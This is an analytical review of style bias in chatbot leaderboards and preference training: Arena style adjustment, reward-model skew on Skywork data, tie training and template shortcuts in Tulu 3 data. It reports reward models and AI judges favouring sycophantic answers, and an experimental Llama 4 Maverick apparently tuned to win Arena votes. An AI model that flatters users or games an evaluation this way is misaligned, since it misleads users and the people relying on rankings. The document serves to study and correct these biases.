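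The mistake arises when individual answers that are longer or more formatted also have better content. The style weights then include some of the value of that content, and the adjustment subtracts that value from the scores of all models that write in that style. The mistake doesn't arise simply because better models use more formatting. If a model were better by the same amount on every question, its strength score could account for that, and the style weights would come from how votes changed as formatting varied between battles.

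*What Wins a Vote?* looked for signs of this in 137,000 votes from the French arena. Models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 that fell to 0.46 after adjustment. This could be because voters like formatting or because better models happen to format more.

On the French site's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Whether this looks like an improvement depends on which model a reader expected to lead, so the researchers compared their own rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the broadest of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adding length and language features lowered it to 0.64.

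The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but chance could explain each difference. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the models matched to the Epoch index, so the comparison with that index can't show whether their large moves were justified. Benchmarks also measure only part of what makes an answer useful. The study recommends publishing both rankings, which seems sensible when neither is clearly more accurate.

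The adjustment also uses one weight for all requests, although the link between style and winning may vary by task. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 39% higher odds of winning for advice and 35% for summaries, but with no clear advantage for translations. If these differences are real, a single weight corrects too little for advice and too much for translations.

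### Measuring traits that a script cannot count

A script can count bold passages but can't measure traits such as enthusiasm. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit that uses a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in their main experiments) to judge which of two answers shows a trait more. The model can also choose "both" or "neither". The toolkit then compares these choices with the human votes, or with a record of which model wrote each answer.

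The result is a number called strength, the product of two others. Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one answer. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often its picks match the votes than coin flips would, and here equals 2 × (share matching − 0.5). Multiplying them out gives

$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{matching pairs}-\text{opposing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the more enthusiastic answer won in 600 of 1,000 pairs and lost in 200, and Gemini rated the two answers equally enthusiastic in the other 200, the strength of enthusiasm would be 0.4. A strength of zero means the trait doesn't help predict the vote.

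In 10,000 English Arena conversations from mid-2024, the strongest traits were structured formatting (strength 0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). Conciseness had a strength of −0.09. Movva and colleagues, using an automatic method, also found a preference for Markdown in Arena data.

The toolkit can also compare people with GPT-4 on the same answers, which Zhang and colleagues' counts could not do. In a dataset called MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all labelled the same 10,000 pairs. Two sets of labels from each human group gave two values for each trait:

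| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured formatting modestly more than people did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model follows simpler rules. Part of the gap may also come from people being less consistent, since random choices pull every strength towards zero.

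### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick. Around the same time, an experimental version was competing on the Arena. Users noticed differences between the two, and on 8 April the Arena's operator released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a "customized model to optimize for human preference".

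Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and compared its answers with the released ones. Positive values mean the Arena version showed the trait more often.

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
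| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of the pairs. Its verbosity and formatting match what Arena voters had favoured in 2024. This fits the operator's description of a model optimised for human preference, but it doesn't show how Meta trained the model or how many votes the model gained from its style.

The original style terms cover length and bold text but not an enthusiastic tone. In April 2025, Arena tested a version of the adjustment that added emojis and tone, as labelled by a Gemini model. Very positive answers had won 64% of their battles against neutral ones. With the extra terms, the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. Like the original method, this adjustment cannot rule out that the more positive answers were also better.

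Arena changed its rules after the episode. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Developers can still test several unreleased versions anonymously and receive conversation data from those tests, so they can tune a model to Arena voters before release.

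## Skywork preference data and the amplification of small imbalances

Arena can adjust its ranking for style, but a reward model learns from whatever imbalances its training pairs contain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, presented by a University of Pennsylvania team at ICLR in 2026, looked for five features in a sample of training pairs, in the choices of reward models trained on the same collection, and in people's choices. The features are length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Sycophancy and vagueness affect an answer's content as well as its style.

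The AI company Skywork assembled its preference pairs from public datasets. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 80,000 of these pairs scored 92.5 on RewardBench. The same model scored 86.9 when trained instead on a mixture of 700,000 pairs from other sources. Many developers of open reward models have since used the Skywork collection, so any imbalance in it could affect many models.

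### Rewriting an answer twice

To isolate each feature, the team used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting, with GPT-4o first adding the feature to its own answer and then removing it again. Let Re(y, 1) be answer y rewritten to have the feature, Re(y, 0) the same answer rewritten to lack it, and R(x, y) the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The effect of the feature is then

$$\delta = R\big(x,\ \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(x,\ \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

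Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 points for a list and 0.5 points for the grammar fixes GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites an answer. The original prose answer scores 2.0, the list version scores 2.8, and the list version rewritten back into prose scores 2.5. Comparing the list version with the original would put the value of a list at 0.8, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.3.

The proof by Reber and colleagues assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present.

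In the vagueness pairs, the unintended changes probably do depend on the direction. In the team's longest published example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. A reward model that favours structure would score that vague answer higher for its layout. The length pairs have a different problem. GPT-4o had to make each answer longer without changing anything else, which is strictly impossible because the longer version must contain either padding or new information. The appendix also mistakenly gives the instruction for removing flattery under the heading for removing structure. The team presumably used the right instruction, because otherwise both answers in those pairs would have been structured.

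### Skew and miscalibration

The team used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Most of the questions for vagueness were about research on language technology. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain, except for vagueness, which three of the paper's authors judged.

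The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives the version with the feature a higher score:

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i>0)$$

N is the number of pairs, Δs_i is the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it, and the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently:

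$$\text{Miscal}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i>0)-\mathbb{1}(h_i)\big|$$

where h_i means that the majority preferred the version with the feature in pair i. Five hypothetical pairs show how the two rates can diverge:

| Pair | Model prefers | People prefer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List | List | No |
| 2 | List | List | No |
| 3 | List | Prose | Yes |
| 4 | List | Prose | Yes |
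| 5 | Prose | List | Yes |

The model's skew is 80% and people's is 60%, a gap of 20 points. But the miscalibration rate is 60%, because all three disagreements count toward it, while in the skew the disagreement in pair 5 partly cancels the other two. A model could match people's skew exactly and still disagree with them about most of the pairs.

### What reward models and people chose

The team tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The next table covers the three features for which the paper states both the model skew, m, and the human skew, h. The last column gives the disagreement rate expected if the models' choices were independent of people's, which is m(1 − h) + h(1 − m).

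| Feature | Models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 13–15% | 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 49% |

(The limit for length follows from the average and the other four rates.)

Structure has by far the lowest miscalibration, but most of that agreement comes from models and people both choosing the structured version nearly every time. On jargon, the models did no better than chance at identifying the pairs in which people would accept technical language. Vagueness was similar, with a skew of about 61% and miscalibration above 50%. On sycophancy, people chose the flattering version about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often and disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs.

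The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. Their judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness, and they chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. All three models are now old, but developers used models of that generation to label data that is still in circulation.

For some features, the human verdicts are an unreliable standard. The team reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure. Actual agreement was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, so in many of those pairs the "human majority" may be close to a coin toss, and even a perfect model would often disagree with it. Agreement was better for jargon (77%) and structure (81%). It was highest for vagueness (86%), but the judges of that feature knew what the researchers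 were looking for.

### Who labelled the Skywork pairs

To trace the models' preferences to the data, the team took 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection and used scripts and GPT-4o to check each answer for the five features. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The paper attributes these choices to human annotators.

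Most of the labels did not come from people. The reward models in the study learned from the second version of the collection, from which Skywork had removed 4,957 pairs because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Subtracting those from the counts that Liu and colleagues published for the first version leaves about 77,000 pairs:

| Part | Pairs | Share | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
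| Magpie (four synthetic sets) | 54,582 | 71% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 11% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 9% | A rule about refusals |

For each Magpie prompt, a Llama model wrote five answers. ArmoRM scored them, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected answers. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from a 70-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues doubted these scores, so they subtracted 0.1 points from the small model's scores by hand.

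Liu and colleagues list the annotator for WildGuardMix as "Human", which is misleading. They made the pairs by rule, preferring a refusal when the prompt was harmful and an answer when it was harmless. The harmfulness labels came largely from GPT-4, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used in *WildGuard* to label and filter the synthetic training items. People checked a sample of 500. Skywork then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of its reward model ranked correctly, so this part of the data was unlikely to conflict with that model's existing tendencies.

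That leaves HelpSteer2, in which people rated the answers. If the 2,500 pairs are a random sample, only about 230 of them are based on human ratings. The 65.5% therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's choices.

ArmoRM showed almost no preference for or against lists in Zhang and colleagues' paired test. Structured answers may therefore have won in the Skywork data because of something that accompanies structure, rather than the structure itself. For example, about half of the Magpie pairs in the first version were maths problems, and a solution in numbered steps may also be more complete. Counting the wins separately for maths and for each source would help to settle this.

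### Three correlations

The team also calculated three correlations, each between how much more of a feature one answer has than the other and whether that answer won.

| Whose choices | Which pairs | Average over the five features |
|---|---|---|
| People | Rewritten pairs | −0.12 |
| Reward model | Rewritten pairs | +0.36 |
| Training labels | 2,500 Skywork pairs | Not stated |

From the first two, the paper concludes that the features are nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. But that ratio compares only the sizes of the two averages, which have opposite signs. The averages also hide large differences between features. For a yes-or-no feature, if each version comes first equally often, the correlation is twice the skew, minus one. People's correlation would then be about +0.79 for structure and −0.58 for jargon, so they could have strong preferences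 about individual features even though their average is near zero.

The third correlation is reported only in a chart, with one point per feature. It is positive for structure and jargon, which fits the 65.5% and 54.4% figures. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the team describe it as largely the same as people's correlation on the rewritten pairs. People usually rejected the longer version, so the training labels apparently did not favour length either.

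### Was the imbalance amplified?

The team suggest that training turns subtle imbalances in the data into stronger preferences. Structured answers won 65.5% of the time in the training pairs and 89.5% of the time in the reward models' choices, but these percentages aren't comparable, so the increase may not reflect amplification. The answers in a training pair also differ in content, which often matters more than layout. The reward models chose between rewritten answers that differed in little besides structure, so even a tiny bonus for structure would decide the result.

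A reward model that learned the 65.5% exactly, with no amplification, and used only structure would score structured answers ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. It would then choose the structured version in every perfectly matched pair, for a skew of 100%, because the skew rate records only which score is higher, not by how much. Comparing the average score gap on the rewritten pairs with 0.64 would be a fairer test of amplification.

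The results for jargon give even less support to the idea that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. Responses with jargon won 54.4% of the training pairs, but the reward models chose them only 47.5% of the time. The models still differ from people because people rejected jargon in about four out of five pairs, a preference that was missing from the training labels.

If the training labels did not favour length, the models' preference for longer answers must have another source. Skywork's two reward models started out as chat models, which may already have had this preference. The other two come from a developer who publishes as Ray2333. Ray2333 had trained an earlier version of the 3-billion-parameter model on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs, apparently the same mixture in which Zhang and colleagues found more lists and bold text among the chosen answers. *GRM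 Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* describes making a related model by training such an earlier version further on Skywork data. If Ray2333's two models in the study have the same history, some of their preferences may predate their Skywork training.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes newer models trained on a much larger collection of 26 million curated pairs, so the rates above may not hold for those models.

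### Are formatting preferences genuine?

People may find structured answers easier to read, in which case a reward model should favour them. The results for structure support this view, because people chose the structured version of each answer about as often as the models did, even though both versions had nominally the same content. For short factual questions like these, there is little sign that the preference is spurious.

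This doesn't settle the matter for other requests. All the questions were single sentences, and the instruction to make an answer "more structured" may have improved the order of its ideas as well as adding a list. Soumik's two human judges only slightly preferred markdown. The preference could also vary with the request, as it did in the French arena votes. The team's prompt for labelling the training pairs includes a question about whether each request calls for a list, so they could split the 65.5% by that label. If lists won just as often when the request didn't call for one, that part of the preference would be hard to defend.

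The defence is weaker for the other features. People usually preferred detailed answers in Hu and colleagues' study, but they chose the longer version in only a third of these pairs, probably because the rewrites added more words than information. People also clearly disliked jargon, so a reward model that is neutral towards it does not reflect their preferences.

Sycophancy is a harder case, because people can sincerely vote for a flattering answer that isn't good for them. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on more than 100,000 human comparisons of chatbots up to June 2026, found that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that models still learn sycophancy from the pooled votes. A reward model could therefore match the human majority on this feature and still encourage flattery.

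### Adding counterexamples

The team then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding training pairs in which the unwanted feature loses. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, a quarter of the 1,000 pairs were ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, added to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

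Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs used the same text with and without a pattern. In these new pairs, the losing answer was already the worse one, so the model can learn to score it lower for its quality as well as for the feature. GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answer, so the model could also learn to penalize signs of rewriting instead of the feature. Learning only that would not improve the test results, because both answers in a test pair are rewrites.

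Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
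| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only vagueness and jargon show a clear improvement in agreement with people. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after as separate samples even though the questions were the same. The gap between models and people grew slightly for structure and sycophancy. This may be chance, but it is also what one would expect, because the models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often, so lowering both rates could only widen the gap.

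The test also suits the method unusually well, because GPT-4o made the training pairs with the same kind of instructions as the test pairs. A model could therefore do better by recognising GPT-4o's way of being vague. Answers written by people or other models would be a harder test.

The team also trained models on 1,500 counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. Vagueness fell from about 61% to 38.5%, and jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

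After training on the counterexamples, the models chose jargon about as rarely as people did, but still not in the same pairs. Miscalibration on jargon fell by 15.1 points from above 50%, to about 35% or more. Two judges who independently picked the jargon version about a fifth of the time would disagree in 34% of pairs. The training seems to have taught the models to penalize technical language in general, but not to identify when a reader would want it.

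## Tied pairs as a correction for style in preference training

In the counterexamples for the Skywork reward models, the answer with the unwanted feature always lost, so nothing in the data would stop a model from penalising that feature too heavily. In a 2026 ICML paper, Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs in which neither answer should be preferred. The proposal follows from their analysis of how preference training comes to reward style.

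### How training puts weight on style

The analysis uses a simplified model that scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Take one feature that makes an answer better, the quality of its content, and one that doesn't, whether it contains a list. In each preference pair, let c be the chosen answer's content quality minus the rejected answer's, and let s be the same difference for lists. The DPO loss for the pair is

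$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta(\theta_c\,c+\theta_s\,s)$$

where θ_c and θ_s are the weights that preference training adds for content and lists. The function σ turns the score gap m into a predicted probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Both weights start at zero. The first training step moves θ_s in proportion to the average of s, so if chosen answers contain lists more often than rejected ones, the model starts to reward lists at once. Where θ_s ends up also depends on how lists and content go together. As long as the score gaps stay small, it settles at

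$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{E[c^2]\,E[s]-E[cs]\,E[c]}{E[c^2]\,E[s^2]-E[cs]^2}$$

where E is the average over all pairs. The first product in the numerator comes from the average style difference, and the second from the correlation between style and quality. Either can give lists a weight without the other.

In the hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, lists won 650 times, either because judges liked lists or because lists accompanied better content. The table applies the formula to both cases, with β = 1. The variable c is +1 if the chosen answer has the better content and −1 if it has the worse, and s is +1 if the chosen answer has the list and −1 if it is prose. In the last row, an engineer has randomly discarded 300 of the lists' 650 wins so that lists and prose win equally often.

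| Dataset | E[s] | E[c] | E[cs] | Weight on content | Weight on lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges like lists | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Lists accompany better content | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0 |
| The same after balancing | 0 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

In the last dataset, lists win exactly half the time, yet the model learns to penalise them. Answers with lists still have better content on average, so content alone would make them win more than half the time, and the model fits the lower win rate by giving lists a negative weight. Length balancing carries the same risk wherever longer answers are more informative.

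The formula is only approximate for score gaps this large. Fitting the full loss to the balanced data gives lists a weight of −0.62. Moya and colleagues found similar underestimates in their simulations when the gaps grew.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the formula depends on averages, not the number of pairs. In one simulation, the team trained a small neural network on pairs in which style correlated with quality, then tested it on pairs with the correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The style weight does little harm while the correlation holds but causes errors once the correlation changes.

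### Why a tie pushes the weight toward zero

Tie training adds pairs of answers that are equal in quality but differ in style. A coin flip decides which answer counts as chosen, and the loss function stays the same. Because c is zero in such a pair, the score gap is just m = βθ_s s. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss and its slope are

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{tie}}}{\partial\theta_s}=\frac{\beta s}{2}\tanh\frac{m}{2}$$

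Suppose the model gives the version with a list a 73% chance of winning. If the coin flip makes the list version the winner, training raises the list weight in proportion to the remaining 27%. If it makes the prose version the winner, training lowers the weight in proportion to 73%. On average, the list weight therefore falls. It would rise on average if the model favoured prose, and there would be no average change if the two scores were equal. The content weight doesn't change, because the answers don't differ in content.

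In the dataset where judges like lists, making 30% of the training pairs ties would lower the list weight from 0.6 to 0.42, and making half of them ties would lower it to 0.3, while the content weight would stay at 1.0. The list weight never reaches zero because the ordinary pairs keep pushing it up. Ties with a larger style contrast lower it more. If style varied five times as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, 30% ties would cut the list weight to about a third of its original value, and the team's linear simulations closely matched this prediction.

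*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the ICML paper, compares ties with counterexamples. A counterexample reduces an unwanted weight more per pair, but too many make the weight negative, whereas ties stop changing the weight once it reaches zero.

### Choosing between hotels

The neural network's accuracy on the reversed pairs rose from about 25% to 70% when ties made up a quarter of its training data. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO on 5,000 choices between two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating decided which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, almost always favoured the better hotel in training. The team then tested the model with the link between these details and the better hotel kept as in training, randomised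 and reversed.

| Training data | As in training | Randomised | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In a separate run, making 10% of the pairs ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11 points, about half the gain from 50% ties.

High-contrast ties helped most. However, of the last two tests, the model trained with them scored almost four points higher on the one that reversed the irrelevant details. A model that had merely stopped using those details should score about the same on both, and with 2,000 test pairs, the gap is probably not chance. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, points out that a model can also score well on a reversed test by learning the opposite shortcut, and therefore reports both tests.

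### Choosing which ties to use

The slope of the tie loss is zero when the model already scores the two answers equally, so training on such a tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* uses this to save computation. It trains a model on the ordinary pairs, uses that model to score a pool of ties, and keeps the ties with the largest score gaps. It then trains a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. The paper also tests a method that needs more computation and estimates how each tie would change the model's reliance on style, but this method brought no consistent advantage.

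They tested the selection on a new version of the hotel task and on a task closer to surface style. For the second, they took pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, in which one answer was safe and the other wasn't. They inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer, usually more into the safe one, and made ties by deleting the diamonds from safe answers. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

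| Test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, details randomised | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, details reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis randomised | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis reversed | – | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

On hotels, 500 selected ties worked nearly as well as the full pool. The emoji bias was harder to remove. Even with all 2,000 ties, the model did better when the diamonds were random than when they were reversed, so it was still using them. Its accuracy on pairs like those in training fell from 96.1% to 92.6% because it relied less on a clue that still works there. Selection also did better in a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, scoring 62.6% against 27.2% on reversed hotels and 71.1% against 63.4% on reversed emojis.

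Adding the ties to a model after preference training worked less well. With the full pool, accuracy on reversed hotels was 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for a model trained with them from the start. The continued model's accuracy improved after the correction, but its score gaps on new ties grew slightly.

### Ties already present in synthetic data

Some synthetic datasets contain tied pairs labeled as if one answer were better. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, taught a model new facts from a small set of documents by training it on synthetic text about them. They then built preference pairs in which a reference answer was always chosen and the model's own answer was always rejected. But an AI judge found the model's answer factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs for QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and in 85% of those for AToKE, a test of facts that change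 over time. When the rejected answer is correct, ordinary DPO lowers its probability because of its style.

Their method keeps the usual label where the rejected answer is wrong and reverses it where the answers differ only in style. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets the weight

$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In their illustration, two of five pairs differ in factual content, so each reversed pair gets a weight w of 2/3. The two ordinary pairs push the model toward the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push back with 3 × 2/3 = 2. Labeling the tied pairs at random would leave the initial push toward the reference style in place, because a tie corrects the model's weight on style only after that weight has grown.

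The calculation assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair, and it guarantees balance only at the start of training. Like the balanced list data above, the reweighted data have no average style difference, but the reference style is correlated with better facts. By Moya and colleagues' formula, long training would therefore leave the model preferring its own style. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit training partly to stay near the starting point.

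| | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| DPO corrected for length (SamPO) | 57.3% | – |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 52,582 pairs, and the AToKE results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 387,287 pairs. The QuALITY figures after preference training are for the best checkpoint of each method, and the ordinary DPO figure is also the best of three learning rates. The new method averaged 58.6% on QuALITY over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the gain is modest. The AToKE gain is much larger but rests on one run per model, although two other models showed the same pattern. GPT-5-mini both sorted the AToKE training pairs and marked the test answers.

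The paper credits the reversed labels and reports that accuracy on QuALITY fell from 59.2% to 55.8% without them. But the run without them used twice the learning rate, and the full method reached only 56.6% at that rate. Better evidence comes from ordinary DPO on filtered data, where dropping pairs whose rejected answer was correct never raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points across nine combinations of filter and learning rate.

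### What the methods need from an audit

Tie training is simplest when an audit has already identified the feature, because an engineer can then make ties by changing it, for example by removing bold text. Selecting ties by score gap also requires a model trained on the uncorrected data, which a developer who discovers the bias after training will already have. Style-debiased DPO works without a named feature, but it needs a reliable judge of whether two answers agree in content, and chosen and rejected answers that differ consistently in style. The Olmo 3 pairs may meet the second condition because their labels depend on which model wrote each answer, but the method has only been tested on factual questions.

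Ties can still help when nobody knows which feature is causing the problem. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* suggests using pairs that annotators call equally good, which some companies apparently collect but leave out of training, and asking a model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality. These ties reduce the weight on any style feature that differs between the paired answers, but have no direct effect on features that never differ. None of the language-model experiments tested this on natural preference data with an unknown bias. Another method, RRM, treats two answers written for other prompts as tied for the current one. *Selective Tie Learning* notes that its theory doesn't cover these pairs because the answers usually differ in content as well as style.

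Small random differences in quality within tied pairs do little damage. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, style varied 50 times as much as quality within tied pairs, and training sharply reduced the style weight while changing the content weight much less. If quality varied as much as style, the random labels would weaken both weights.

Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose annotators who like lists call two answers equal when the one with the list has slightly worse content. Training pushes the gap between the answers' total scores toward zero, so lists must get a positive weight to offset the worse content. The model then learns the annotators' trade-off between lists and content. In the comments on the post, its authors accept that tie training can't take a model beyond the best judgement available for finding ties.

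An engineer who makes ties by removing formatting can weaken a preference that the model should keep, such as preferring a recipe with numbered steps to a one-paragraph version.

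## Sentence templates and a stock phrase in the Tulu 3 instruction data

Ties and counterexamples correct preference training, but a model can learn a stylistic association earlier, from example answers without labels. Two audits looked for such associations in the data behind Tülu 3, a family of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the models' training data and the instructions they gave to the language models that wrote the synthetic parts.

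The fine-tuning data contain 939,344 prompts with answers, from 19 sources. Four of them show the range:

| Part | Prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Persona MATH | 149,960 | GPT-4o wrote the problems and the solutions |
| WildChat | 100,000 | Users' questions with GPT-4's answers |
| FLAN v2 | 89,982 | Older language-processing datasets, set into fixed question patterns |
| No Robots | 9,500 | Expert workers |

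The Tulu 3 team generally kept existing answers if they came from people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to write most of the rest. One audit examined FLAN v2, and the other sampled the whole mixture and found a stock phrase that traces back to Persona MATH.

### Grammar as a clue to the task

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models learn to recognise a task from the grammar of the request. It uses part-of-speech templates, which are sequences of word classes that recur in a dataset. For example, "Where is Paris located?" and "When was Rome founded?" share the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle.

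They call a template spuriously predictive of a domain (a subject or task) when it is much more common there than in the dataset as a whole. That is a loose definition, because people ask about places with "where" for a good reason. The association does harm only if a model follows the template when the words ask for something else. To find out, the team tests each prompt in five wordings:

| Wording | Example | Keeps the grammar | Keeps the meaning |
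|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be responding to the template, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To distinguish these explanations, the team asks about the same pair using templates from another domain. Only a model that had memorised the pair would still answer "France".

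### A dataset in which only the sentence pattern identifies the task

For a controlled experiment, the team built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each type of fact had its own deliberately neutral sentence template. The template for countries was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The team fine-tuned OLMo-2, another open model from the Allen Institute, on these examples and tested it on each fact with the fact's own template and with one from another domain. The table gives the share of correct answers for the smallest and largest instruction-tuned models.

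| Wording | 1B, own template | 1B, other domain's | 13B, own template | 13B, other domain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the exact wording fell from 0.94 to 0.40 with another domain's template. The 7-billion-parameter model and the versions without instruction training showed similar drops, so neither larger size nor instruction training prevented the drop.

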